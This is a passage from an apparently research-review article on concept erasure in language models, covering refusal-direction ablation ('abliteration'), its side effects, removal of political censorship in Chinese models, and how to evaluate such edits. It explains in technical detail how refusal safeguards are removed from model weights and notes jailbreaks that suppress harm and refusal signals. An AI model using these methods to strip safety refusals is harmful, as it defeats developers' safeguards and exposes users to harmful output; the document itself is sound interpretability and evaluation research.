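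Schessl ran each sequence only once, and the edits were strong enough in the smallest model to damage unrelated facts. Part of the drop may come from this damage rather than from the return of a stored memory. The order of the deletions also mattered. In Qwen3-0.6B, removing the Eiffel Tower and Louvre facts in one order left the loss on the untouched Colosseum fact at 0.85, while the opposite order left it at 6.50. Checking a deletion therefore gives evidence only about that version of the model, and a developer needs to repeat the check after every later edit.

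## Removing a chat model's tendency to refuse

Many unlearning methods don't specify what a model should write in place of the deleted knowledge. People who remove a chat model's refusals rarely have to think about this, because a model that stops refusing usually does what the user asked. The edit therefore looks as if it replaced refusal with compliance, even though it adds nothing to the model.

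### One direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. In each model they found one direction, the *refusal direction*, that largely controlled refusal. Ablating it made the models answer most of the harmful requests they had refused, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga and warned that yoga could be dangerous.

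The "refusal direction" is named for what it does, which may differ from what it represents. Arditi and colleagues found it by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, and they acknowledge that it could represent "harm" or "danger". If so, ablating it might remove some of the model's ability to recognise danger as well as its tendency to refuse.

### More than one direction

Ablating one direction can be enough to stop refusals even if other directions also control them. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found several independent refusal directions, as well as cone-shaped regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. They warn that ablating one direction can change the effect of another even when the two are at right angles.

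The number of directions needed to control refusal depends on why the model refuses. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested two models, Llama and Qwen, in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. A single direction was enough to control refusals of harmful requests, and several different directions each worked about equally well. But when the researchers instructed the models to refuse every request, even five directions together did not reliably control refusal. Llama kept refusing after the ablation, and Qwen's answers became incoherent.

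Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, tasks the model can't perform and questions with missing information. Each kind had its own direction, but adding any of them made the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. The directions differed mainly in the wording of the refusals they produced. One based on incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, while one based on requests that treat the model as a person made it stress that it isn't human.

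Ablation separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. After Joad and colleagues ablated a direction based on harmful requests, the models still refused roughly 30 to 50 percent of the requests they had other reasons to decline. Ablating a direction based on all 11 kinds suppressed refusals much more broadly, so the kinds do seem to share a component.

Some models have no single direction that can be removed to stop refusals. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tried several directions on GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. One stopped 88 percent of refusals, but only by making the text incoherent. The best result with coherent text was 4 percent of refusals stopped.

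The extent of the edit also matters, as Che and Li's control experiment at a single place in Gemma suggested. Reblitz-Richardson applied a narrow version of the ablation to OLMo-3 and tested it on 100 harmful requests. The model answered 17 requests it had previously refused and refused 33 it had previously answered.

### Compliance as the fallback

Developers train chat models to follow instructions and, separately, to decline harmful ones, so a model that declines a request has often learned how to answer it as well. Suppose a model's reply to a harmful request begins with "Sorry" with a probability of 0.97, "Sure" with 0.02 and anything else with 0.01. If an edit removes "Sorry" and leaves the other ratios unchanged, the probability of "Sure" rises to 0.67. Unlike "the", which the model produced after "Paris" was deleted, "Sure" begins the kind of answer the editor wants.

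Arditi and colleagues' edit uses no examples of harmful answers, so the model must have learned to write them before the edit. This limits what deletion can achieve. For instance, it could not make a model refer users to a helpline unless the model already tended to do so.

Removing a model's tendency to refuse doesn't guarantee that it will comply. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) reports that automatic classifiers labeled 16.8 percent of responses after ablation as neither refusals nor harmful. These could be harmless answers, evasions or nonsense. Arditi and colleagues scored refusal and harmfulness separately because a reply without "I'm sorry" can still be incoherent or fail to do what the user asked.

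Sometimes a model that stops refusing has no correct answer to give. When Gemma stopped declining questions about unfamiliar people and films, most of its new answers were probably invented. Removing safety refusals needn't cause this problem, because *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) found that the direction for recognising an unanswerable question is nearly at right angles to the safety-refusal direction. But given the warning from Wollschläger and colleagues, the angle alone doesn't guarantee that ablating one direction leaves the other intact.

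### Whether the model still recognises harm

A model that answers a harmful request may still represent the request as harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They identified a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. Adding the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while adding the refusal direction mostly produced refusals without changing the models' judgement of harm. Training models to accept harmful requests also barely changed their internal representation of harm.

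Reblitz-Richardson repeated the harmfulness test. Adding the harm direction reversed 33 percent of one Qwen model's judgements. It first appeared to reverse 23 percent of Llama's, but it reversed none in a better-controlled version of the test.

Reblitz-Richardson also ablated the refusal direction in three models and tested their moral judgement on 48 scenarios. The table shows how often each model refused harmful requests and how often it judged the scenarios correctly.

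| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Correct judgements before | Correct judgements after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.5% | 0% | 75.0% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 0% | 87.5% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 47.5% | 75.0% | 60.4% |

The changes in OLMo and Qwen amount to two or three scenarios, which could easily be noise. Llama got seven more scenarios wrong after the edit, whereas ablating random directions of the same size left its score at about 74.7 percent. A weaker version of the edit already lowered Llama's score by 8.3 points, even though the model still refused 90 percent of harmful requests.

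Reblitz-Richardson suggests that Llama's refusals depend on a broad range of moral content, while OLMo's depend mainly on a narrow signal of harm. If so, editing Llama's refusals would disturb more of its moral judgement. This explanation fits the table, but the models differ in many other ways.

In all three models, probes could still distinguish moral from neutral text perfectly after the ablation. But this task may be too easy to reveal a partial loss, since the OLMo probe had also scored 100 percent at every stage of training that Reblitz-Richardson checked. Telling moral from neutral text is also different from recognising that a particular request is dangerous.

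Recognising harm and refusing are also partly linked. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), ablating a harm direction lowered refusals from about 94 to 60 percent in two models. That direction evidently contributes to refusals, but the models can often refuse without it. According to *HARC* (2026), jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals, work by suppressing the harmfulness and refusal directions. So the method used to stop refusals may affect how much of a model's representation of harm remains.

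### A task with no refusals

In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) used stock-market decisions to test whether removing refusals also changes behaviour unrelated to refusing. "Abliteration" is the popular name for deleting the refusal direction from a model's weights.

The experiment compared the official versions of a Gemma 4 and a Qwen3 model with edited versions from one publisher. Each model received the same reports and debate transcripts about 60 Polish companies in each of 18 weeks, and had to bet on whether each share price would rise or fall. It also had to state its confidence and write one sentence arguing against its own decision. Each model attempted every case five times, making 5,400 decisions in total.

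The two unedited models never refused in 10,800 decisions, but they refused nearly all of a small set of sensitive requests, so they did have refusals to remove. Weekly share prices are close to unpredictable, and no model showed any forecasting skill, so a consistent difference between two versions of a model reflects their inclinations rather than their ability.

The table shows how the edited models differed from the originals, with 95 percent intervals for the main result.

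| Measure | Gemma | Qwen | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets on a rise | +12.2 points (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 points (5.0 to 9.7) | Preregistered, confirmed |
| Length of the sentence against the decision | +4.0 words | +7.4 words | Exploratory |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words | From 3.68 to 2.73 | From 3.46 to 1.29 | Exploratory |
| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 | Exploratory |

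Fafuła preregistered three predictions, recording them before collecting the data. Only the first, the shift towards optimism, was confirmed as planned. The second was that the edited models would make fewer decisions with a confidence of 0.45 or less, but hardly any model reported confidence that low. The third was that the edited models would use fewer words of doubt. The results agree with this, but Fafuła finalized the word list only after the run and so treats the finding as exploratory.

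The shift towards optimism is the strongest result. It appeared in 16 of the 18 weeks in both families, and in falling markets as well as rising ones.

The language results need more careful interpretation. Fafuła describes the longer sentences as self-justification, although the prompt asked for an argument against the decision. Longer sentences also lower the rate of uncertainty words if the number of such words stays the same. Both edited models used more concessions such as "although". If these count as doubt, the edited Gemma expressed slightly more doubt than the original, and only the edited Qwen expressed less.

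The reversal in confidence depends on a tiny change in Gemma's average confidence. The share of Gemma's decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or less changed more, rising from 16 to 30 percent, but Fafuła chose that threshold after seeing the data.

### Collateral damage or released caution

Fafuła concludes that these changes are collateral damage, for two reasons. The unedited models never refused the task, so the edit had no refusals to remove. And if the edit had only revealed suppressed opinions, confidence should have risen in both families.

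The first argument assumes that a refusal direction does nothing unless the model refuses. Suppose that a model refuses when its activation along the direction exceeds 5, and that a question about shares produces an activation of 2. Ablation sets this to 0. The model answers the question either way, but if an activation of 2 makes its answers a little more cautious, ablation removes that caution.

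The required answer format may also have prevented refusals. The models had to choose "up" or "down", and *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that making a model answer with a letter suppresses its refusals. The refusal direction could therefore have been active even if the models never refused.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives a possible example of refusal ablation changing more than refusals. The researchers inserted concepts such as "bread" into a Gemma model's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Ablating the refusal direction raised correct reports of an injection from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false reports rose only from 0 to 7.3 percent. The researchers suspect that refusal training had taught the model to deny having inner states. Counting refusals would presumably have missed the change, because the unedited model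 mostly answered "no" instead of declining to answer.

The second argument is also inconclusive, because a loss of trained caution would produce roughly the same increase in optimism and drop in uncertainty words. Such a loss would not necessarily raise the confidence score in every model, and the contrary evidence is an average change of only 0.008. Fafuła also acknowledges that the edit may have made the models more positive or agreeable in general, which a task about shares can't distinguish from financial optimism.

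A general loss of ability probably isn't the cause, because all the models followed the output format in every decision, and Qwen scored the same on the other checks of instruction-following before and after the edit. The template is also a less likely explanation. The edited Gemma came with an outdated one that garbled the prompt, but Fafuła repeated Gemma's entire run with the correct one.

The most important gap is that Fafuła did not test a control edit, so any weight change of similar size might have made the models more optimistic. Reblitz-Richardson, by contrast, could attribute Llama's loss of moral judgement to the refusal direction because random directions of the same size had almost no effect. The publisher's exact procedure is also not fully public, and it may have changed more than the refusal direction.

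The side effects may also depend on which refusal direction the editor removes. Arditi and colleagues found that removing a refusal direction hardly changed scores on general exams but consistently lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test that includes questions about misinformation and conspiracies. In Gemma 2 9B, Wollschläger and colleagues measured a drop on TruthfulQA from 61.1 to 52.8 percent with the usual direction, but only to 56.7 percent with one they had optimised to preserve the model's other behaviour. At least part of the loss therefore came from the choice of direction.

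The vocabulary may have changed because refusal overlaps with expressions of doubt. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) found that suppressing 20 features linked to possibility made a model switch to flat assertions on all 206 prompts where it had correctly expressed uncertainty, while suppressing random features had no such effect. If the refusal direction overlaps with features like these, ablating it would weaken them too. As a related check, Fafuła proposes measuring how closely the refusal direction aligns with a direction for optimism or caution in each model. Measuring how active the refusal direction is on the share questions would test the released-caution explanation more directly.

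## Removing political censorship from language models

Fafuła showed that the edited models had become more optimistic about share prices, but could not tell whether their answers had become more accurate, because none of the models could forecast prices. Accuracy is easier to test on political history. If a model stops refusing to discuss how the Chinese army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989, an evaluator can compare its new answers with the historical record.

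Chinese regulations require public AI services to follow "core socialist values" and forbid them to undermine national unity. Models from Chinese developers often refuse questions about subjects such as Tiananmen or Tibet, or answer with the government's account. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, point out that safety training and censorship both aim to prevent outputs the model's trainer doesn't want. Whether people call this safety or censorship depends on their values. The methods for removing refusals apply to both.

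### What a refusal can hide

A refusal does not show what the model would otherwise write. Suppose a model answers a question about 1989 in one of four ways, and an edit removes the refusals without changing the ratios between the other answers.

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.90 | 0 |
| Government's account | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Accurate account | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Invented facts | 0.01 | 0.10 |

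Before the edit, the model was twice as likely to give the government's account as the accurate one, and it still is afterwards. If the accurate account had been twice as likely instead, the same edit would produce a mostly truthful model. Refusals would fall from 90 percent to zero in both cases, so counting refusals wouldn't distinguish the two models.

### Ablating political sensitivity

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, tested what four models write once an edit removes the signal that a question is politically sensitive. Frank calculated the average activation for 24 sensitive questions and for 24 matched questions on other subjects, and used the difference as the direction $v$. The edit was

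$$h' = h - \alpha\,\langle h, v \rangle v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha = 1$, this is ordinary ablation.

Frank concludes that GLM-4-9B, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini answered accurately after the edit, but human raters judged only 17 of 32 answers accurate, up from 15 before it. Partly accurate answers rose from 5 to 7. These models had refused only 4 to 10 percent of a similar set of questions before the edit, so there were few refusals to turn into answers. The edit did not make the models less accurate.

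The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, confabulated, or presented false information as fact. It wrote about Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and about Waterloo instead of the Hundred Flowers campaign, a political episode in 1950s China. Frank puts the confabulation rate at 72 percent. The table shows what Qwen3-8B wrote after Frank ablated either the political direction or a safety direction derived by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones.

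| Qwen3-8B's answer | Political direction (96 answers) | Safety direction (48 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong event | 39% | 0% |
| Wrong date | 20% | 6% |
| Generic text that loses the topic | 14% | 2% |
| Incoherent | 19% | 15% |
| Refusal | 0% | 35% |
| Evasion | 1% | 23% |
| Partly accurate | 0% | 13% |
| Accurate | 1% | 0% |

The 72 percent figure applies only to the political direction in this one model. Frank describes it as the share of answers with a wrong event or a wrong date, but those two categories add up to 59 percent. Including generic text brings the total to 73 percent, which matches the published figure apart from rounding.

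The table also combines answers from several strengths of the edit. For Qwen3-8B, Frank set $\alpha$ to 2, 5, 8, 12 and 20. At 2, the activation's component along the direction keeps its size but changes sign, and at 8 it becomes seven times as large in the opposite direction. Frank reports that most refusals persisted at 2, that they were gone at 8, and that the text became less coherent at 20. All of these settings push the model away from political sensitivity instead of just deleting the direction, and some of the confabulation may come from that push. Separate results for each strength would help to settle this.

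Frank instead proposes that Qwen3-8B stores the instruction to censor a topic together with facts about the topic, so an edit that removes one also removes the other. Frank's method of finding the direction could have a similar effect in any model. The sensitive questions were about a handful of Chinese topics and the matched questions were not, so the difference between them probably contains the topics as well as their sensitivity.

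The results for the safety direction suggest that strong edits don't always make Qwen3-8B name the wrong event. But the formula multiplies the existing component, so if political questions have a smaller component along the safety direction, the edit was also weaker.

Frank ran further controls with directions for sentiment and formality and with random directions, at six layers each. Qwen3-8B refused 23.6 percent of a larger set of political questions, and none of the controls changed that rate by more than 2.8 percentage points. A direction built from Tiananmen questions alone reduced refusals on that topic from about 100 percent to zero. A broader political direction, built from eight topics, lowered the rate on the larger set only to about 18.4 percent, a change not far beyond what the controls produced. In Phi, one control changed the refusal rate by 8.3 points, although the unedited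 model had refused only 6.3 percent of the questions.

These controls counted only refusals, so they don't show whether an equally strong push in a random direction would also make Qwen3-8B write about Pearl Harbor.

### Taiwan, 1989 and two edited models

*Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) compares two open models, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next from a Chinese developer and Nemotron 3.5 Bolt from the American company NVIDIA, with versions from which other people had removed the refusal direction. All four versions were heavily compressed, to roughly two bits per weight, which may itself have affected the answers. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament, and the main questions were about Taiwan, which has its own elected government but which the People's Republic of China (PRC) claims as its territory.

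Ko wrote or borrowed pairs of opposing statements. For example, one statement says that Taiwan is not under the PRC's jurisdiction, and the other says that it belongs to the PRC. Ko asked each model whether each statement was true, in three different phrasings, and measured the average probability of "yes". The score for a pair is

$$d = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{Taiwan's side}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{PRC's side})$$

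and Index S is the average of $d$ over all the pairs. A model that always agrees with Taiwan's side and rejects the PRC's scores +1, and a model that does the reverse scores −1. A model that says "yes" to everything scores 0, because the two probabilities cancel.

The table shows the results for 16 pairs about sovereignty. Ko asked each question in the Traditional characters used in Taiwan, in the Simplified characters used in mainland China, and in English.

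| Model | Traditional | Simplified | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt, original | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
| Bolt, refusal direction removed | +0.61 | +0.11 | +0.62 |
| Qwen, original | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, refusal direction removed | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| Same edited Qwen with a system prompt | +0.97 | +0.95 | +0.93 |

Removing the refusal direction raised Qwen's scores by 0.21 to 0.34, but its most likely answer still matched the PRC's central claim. When Ko asked whether Taiwan is part of the PRC, the probability of "yes" fell from 0.92 to 0.77 in Traditional characters, from 1.00 to 0.98 in Simplified characters and from 0.90 to 0.80 in English.

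The same edit brought out much more accurate information about the events of 1989, which the model apparently already had. Ko collected 27 answers from each version to open questions about 1989. The original Qwen refused in 23 of them and never wrote that the army had fired on civilians. The edited version never refused. On the pair of statements about whether the army fired on civilians, the original scored between −0.01 and 0.14, depending on the script or language, and the edited version scored between 0.63 and 0.85.

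Even so, some of the government's account remained. The edited Qwen sometimes called the protests a "political turmoil", an official term, without attributing it to the government. In Simplified characters, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to the statement that the protests were a "counter-revolutionary riot" and 0.67 to the statement that they were a peaceful pro-democracy movement.

The same edit to the same model had different effects on the two topics. Once the edit removed the refusals, the model could answer accurately about the 1989 shooting. On Taiwan, the original model hardly ever refused and mostly asserted the PRC's position, so an edit aimed at refusals had much less to change.

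Ordinary training text is one likely source of that position. In a sample of 740,000 Chinese web documents, Ko found that pages in Simplified characters that mentioned Taiwan were 3.7 times as likely as those in Traditional characters to contain the PRC's political terms. The sample isn't either model's training data, but the pattern would explain why the script matters so much. The original Bolt gave "Taiwan is part of the PRC" a probability of 0.91 in Simplified characters and 0.06 in Traditional ones. Bolt comes from an American company, so a model can absorb the PRC's position without having a Chinese developer.

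### A model that agrees with both sides

Bolt's scores changed by at most 0.06 after the edit. This is weak evidence about removing censorship, because the original Bolt refused in only one of 243 answers to open questions. The published edit also removed only about half of the refusal direction from some of the weight tables it targeted.

The edit made Bolt more willing to say "yes". In Traditional characters, the probability that it would call Taiwan a country rose from 0.22 to 0.51. The probability that it would call Taiwan part of the PRC also rose, from 0.42 to 0.60 in one phrasing. An evaluator who asked only the second question could conclude that removing refusals had exposed a hidden bias towards the PRC. Ko drew that conclusion from a small pilot study in which one answer flipped from "no" to "yes", but dropped it when results from the paired statements showed that agreement had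 risen for both.

Ko had no control edit for either model, so we can't be sure that Qwen's larger shift came from removing the refusal direction. The edited Qwen also stored 89 of its weight tables at higher precision than the original, which could have changed some answers.

### Supplying the intended answer

Ko also tested the edited Qwen with a four-sentence system prompt, an instruction that the model reads before the user's question. In it, Ko told the model that the user was in Taiwan and that the Republic of China (Taiwan), as its government calls it, was a sovereign state outside the PRC's jurisdiction, and instructed it to explain the PRC's claims without presenting them as fact. Scores rose to between +0.93 and +0.97 (the last row of Ko's table), and the difference between the scripts almost disappeared.

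The installation works while the prompt is there, but this doesn't show that the model has better knowledge. The prompt states the answers to many of the questions, and Ko expects that a prompt asserting the opposite would work as well. The prompt also raised the scores on questions about 1989, which it didn't mention, so it did more than give the model facts to repeat.

Ko also tried to install the position by steering, though only in the edited Bolt. On eight new pairs of statements, adding a direction for Taiwan's side raised the index by 0.04 to 0.06, while subtracting it lowered the index by 0.07 to 0.11. The increase was smaller partly because the scores were already fairly high and had less room to rise.

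A high score means agreement with Ko's reference position, which is contested. The 16 pairs include both factual questions, such as which government administers Taiwan, and political ones, such as who should decide its future. The PRC rejects Taiwan's claim to sovereignty, and people in Taiwan disagree about how to describe their state. Ko bases the reference position on the constitution of the Republic of China and acknowledges that no reference is neutral.

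Wording also affects the scores. When Ko replaced "Taiwan" with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" and named the PRC in full, scores without the system prompt rose by 0.10 to 0.33, which is about as large as the effect of removing Qwen's refusals. The questions about 1989 are therefore a better test of whether an edit brings out accurate knowledge, although there were only three pairs.

### Removing refusals or training for honesty

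An editor who wants accurate answers could train the model to be honest instead of only removing its refusals. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on 90 questions about 12 censored topics. They collected more than 1,500 relevant facts from an uncensored model and checked them with another. They then asked each question ten times and counted a fact as surfaced if the answers stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it.

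The honesty training used examples that had nothing to do with the censored topics. In some, the model answered honestly despite an instruction to deceive, and in others it admitted to an earlier deception. Any new facts in its answers about the censored topics must therefore have come from its earlier training.

| Version | Qwen3-32B: surfaced | Qwen3-32B: contradicted | Qwen3-VL-8B: surfaced | Qwen3-VL-8B: contradicted |
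|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8% | 22.2% | 26.5% | 43.8% |
| Refusal direction removed | 85.7% | 9.0% | 42.5% | 38.0% |
| Honesty training | 77.3% | 16.6% | 73.2% | 20.2% |

Removing refusals worked better in the larger model, while honesty training worked much better in the smaller one. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing refusals brought out some missing facts but left most of the false claims, and honesty training more than halved the false claims. No method eliminated false claims in either model.

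Neither row is a pure test of its method. The versions without a refusal direction came from a public source and had some further training to repair damage, and that training may also have affected their honesty. Training on ordinary chat examples also made the models more truthful, though less so than honesty training did, so part of the benefit of honesty training may come from weakening the earlier censorship training.

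The choice of questions also put refusal removal at a disadvantage. Casademunt and colleagues chose questions that often produced false answers over ones the models always refused. They expected that removing refusals would easily be the best method on questions that were always refused. That seems plausible if the model has learned the facts, but I don't think it follows from a high refusal rate alone, since a model can also refuse questions it would otherwise most likely answer falsely.

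These results also help to interpret the confabulation in Frank's Qwen3-8B. Honesty training elicited nearly three quarters of the facts from Qwen3-VL-8B, a model of the same family and about the same size. Qwen3-8B therefore probably stores more information about Tiananmen than its answers about Pearl Harbor suggest, and the edit may have cut off access to it. But a model that had never learned the facts might also invent an event once it stopped refusing, as Gemma probably did with unfamiliar basketball players, so the answers alone would not show whether a model had lost access to a fact or never learned it.

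### Fewer refusals in newer models

Refusals can also disappear because the developer trains a new model differently. Frank compared three generations of Qwen text models on 16 politically sensitive questions in Chinese. Google's AI model Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each answer from 1 (neutral information) to 5 (pure government propaganda).

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, studied four generations of Qwen models that read images as well as text. They ran 2,412 trials on each, half in Chinese and half in English, and measured how often an answer advanced the Chinese government's narrative. One model, for example, described a column of tanks in Beijing as a "military parade".

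| Qwen generation | Frank: refusals | Frank: propaganda score | Yang and colleagues: refusals | Yang and colleagues: official narrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | not tested | not tested | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| 2.5 | 6.2% | 4.33 | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| 3 | 25% | 4.83 | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| 3.5 | 0% | 5.00 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Frank's refusal rate rose from one question in 16 to four, then dropped to none in both Qwen3.5 models tested. Two of the larger model's answers were short official scripts that the judge also considered close to refusals. With so few questions, the drop from 25 percent to zero is weak evidence of a trend. The larger study provides better evidence that official framing increased. Its refusals also fell overall, though they rose again in the last generation. The models differ in size and design as well as training, so neither comparison identifies the cause.

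A user can recognise a refusal and look for the information elsewhere, but a fluent answer that repeats the official narrative gives no such warning. Yang and colleagues found that a simple automated search for typical refusal phrases also missed most of these answers, catching 73 percent of refusals but only 4.6 percent of the answers that advanced the official narrative.

### Where AI judges and people disagree

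Someone has to read the answers to recognise political framing, and researchers often give this job to another AI model. Frank compared how AI judges and a human rater sorted 96 answers from edited and unedited models into eight categories, such as accurate, partly accurate, wrong event or evasion. Gemini agreed with the human on 54 percent of answers and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 57 percent, while a second human agreed with the first on 80 percent.

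Most of the disagreement was about evasion. The human called 16 percent of the answers evasive, Haiku 32 percent and Gemini 45 percent. Gemini called 43 answers evasive, but the human agreed on only 14 of them and classed about half of the rest as partly accurate. With just three categories (confabulated, not confabulated and refused), both AI judges agreed with the human on almost 90 percent of answers. AI judges therefore seem good enough to show that Qwen3-8B confabulated, but much less reliable at telling an incomplete answer from an evasive one.

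Yang and colleagues found an error in the opposite direction. They compared two AI judges with the majority view of three human experts on 200 answers. The judges flagged fewer than half of the answers that the experts considered favourable to the official narrative, though they were usually right about the ones they flagged. The experts often disagreed about which answers were favourable. The two studies used different judges, instructions and categories, so a researcher can't correct an AI judge's political scores by a fixed amount.

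Keyword scoring can be worse. Ko applied the rules of two benchmarks about Taiwan, one of them Ko's own earlier work, to the open answers. The original Bolt failed on 89 answers, but 64 of them did not assert the PRC's position. Most of those 64 only reported or denied the PRC's claim. Across the models, some answers that said Taiwan is *not* part of the PRC failed because the sentence contains a forbidden phrase.

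The uncertainty about AI judges also affects Frank's comparison of Qwen generations. All of its propaganda scores come from Gemini, and no human rater checked the perfect 5.00 score for the Qwen3.5 models.

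## How an evaluation can tell removal, replacement and damage apart

The Qwen3.5 models answered all the political questions, so anyone who only counted refusals would have concluded that the censorship was gone. Other kinds of concept erasure have the same problem. The table gives one experiment for each of the eight cases described so far.

| Experiment | Deleted | Meant to follow | What followed | What revealed it |
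|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, face images | An attribute of the faces | Nothing | Neural networks could still read the attribute | A new nonlinear classifier, tested on new faces |
| Gong and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | The hidden step in a two-step question | The partner's answer | After deletion alone, neither answer in 65% of trials | The ranks of both answers |
| Che and Li, Llama | The signal for an unfamiliar name | An attempt to answer | Almost as much declining as before | Separate tests of removal and installation |
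| Holmov and colleagues, fact edits | The old fact | The new fact | The new answer, with the old one still stored | Setting a few weights to zero, which brought the old answer back |
| Dziekan and colleagues, 3D objects | A shape, material or object | A chosen anchor | With UCE and OCE, the anchor in only about a third of outputs | The redirect rate |
| Gandikota and colleagues, Zephyr | Dangerous biology | A novice's reply or a change of subject | Fluent rambling | Reading the answers |
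| Fafuła, share prices | Refusals | Otherwise unchanged behaviour | More bets on rising prices | A task that neither version refused |
| Frank, Qwen3-8B | The signal of political sensitivity | An accurate account | Wrong events, wrong dates or garbled text in 78% of answers | Sorting the answers into eight categories |

In seven of the eight experiments, a simple check for the target would have suggested success. In the exception, Che and Li's, removing the direction had so little effect that it looked unimportant, although installing it reproduced most of the natural behaviour.

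### Scoring four outcomes instead of one

Suppose a developer wants to replace a model's old answer with a new one and tries two edits, X and Y. An evaluator asks the model the same 100 questions before and after each edit and sorts the replies into four groups.

| Reply | Before | After X | After Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old answer | 90 | 10 | 12 |
| Intended answer | 2 | 4 | 74 |
| Another answer | 5 | 61 | 10 |
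| Incoherent text | 3 | 25 | 4 |

A typical forgetting score measures the share of old answers that disappeared:

$$\text{forgetting} = 1 - \frac{\text{old answers after}}{\text{old answers before}}$$

Only Y replaced anything, although X scores slightly higher (0.89 against 0.87). X raised the number of intended answers from 2 to 4, which could easily be chance, and it mostly produced substitutions and incoherent text. The difference between 10 and 12 old answers is also well within the noise expected from 100 questions.

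The totals also give a minimum for how many old answers each edit changed. Before the edits, the model gave something other than the old answer to only ten questions, so at least 64 of Y's 74 intended answers must have replaced an old one. Likewise, at least 15 of X's 25 incoherent replies must have replaced an old answer. An evaluator can get the exact numbers with almost no extra work by comparing the replies question by question.

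Whether X failed depends on the aim. If the developer only wanted to stop the old answer, X worked about as well as Y, though it did more damage. If the developer wanted to match a reference model, X's 61 other answers might be right, provided they are varied guesses and not one wrong answer repeated. The evaluator should therefore keep the text of the other answers as well as counting them.

If the developer wants a replacement, replies that contain both answers should count as old answers, because the old content is still there.

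### From cheap tests to expensive ones

The four counts show what a user would see, but not what caused it or whether it will last. Further tests can answer those questions. It makes sense to run them roughly in order of effort, so that an edit like X fails before anyone runs the more demanding ones.

| Step | What a good result supports | What it cannot show | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the intended answer in advance | Nobody chose the aim to fit the results | Whether the aim is a good one | Planning |
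| Sort free text into four outcomes | Users will see the intended answer | Whether the old answer is still stored | Judges, and people to check them |
| Delete only, add only, and make random edits of equal size | This particular edit caused the change | Whether the model normally works this way | One more full run for each control |
| Test related and unrelated abilities | The damage is limited | Damage to anything untested | More test questions |
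| Look for hidden copies and try to recover the old answer | The old answer resists the methods tried | Whether another method would recover it | From a few prompts to further training |
| Compare with a reference model | The edited model behaves as if it had never seen the data | Whether that behaviour is safe or useful | Another training run |

In *Generative Model Unlearning*, a survey covering text, images and other outputs, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ask evaluators to specify in advance the prompts on which the target must not appear, the prompts on which the model should behave as before, and a rule for recognising the target in an output. Their formal goal limits how often the target appears and penalises changes elsewhere. It doesn't specify what should appear instead, so both removal and replacement could meet it. A developer who wants a replacement must also specify the intended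 answer and its acceptable variants.

Xu and colleagues also want evaluators to set pass marks before judging the results and not to drop a failed component from the claim afterwards.

The target concept must also appear in the model's output before the edit. Dziekan and colleagues tried up to ten random starting points for each prompt until every classifier recognised the concept in the unedited model's output. They reused those prompts and starting points after the edit, so a missing concept was unlikely to be due to chance.

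**Scoring free text.** Small samples can be badly misleading. Frank compared how often models censored questions about China and matched questions about Western countries. With eight questions of each kind, Kimi-K2 appeared to censor the Chinese topics 88 percentage points more often, but with 32 the gap was only 9 points. For Baidu's ERNIE, the same increase in sample size changed the result from 50 points less often to 74 points more often. AI judges' scores also need checking against human ratings, since the two differed on evasive answers in particular.

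Suppose a random edit as large as Y leaves 20 old answers and produces 3 intended ones. General disturbance could then account for most of the fall in old answers. The 74 intended answers would still need another explanation, because a random disturbance is unlikely to produce one particular answer so often. Running the deletion and the addition separately would show which was responsible.

A fair control has to change the activation by about as much as erasing the concept does. Giving every direction a length of one does not ensure this. If the activation is (6, 1), erasing the first coordinate changes it by 6 and erasing the second changes it by only 1, although both directions have length one.

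The controls can use a lot of computing time because they repeat the main experiment. Gong and colleagues estimate that reproducing all their work takes about 500 hours on an A100, a data-centre chip, though this includes experiments unrelated to swapping concepts.

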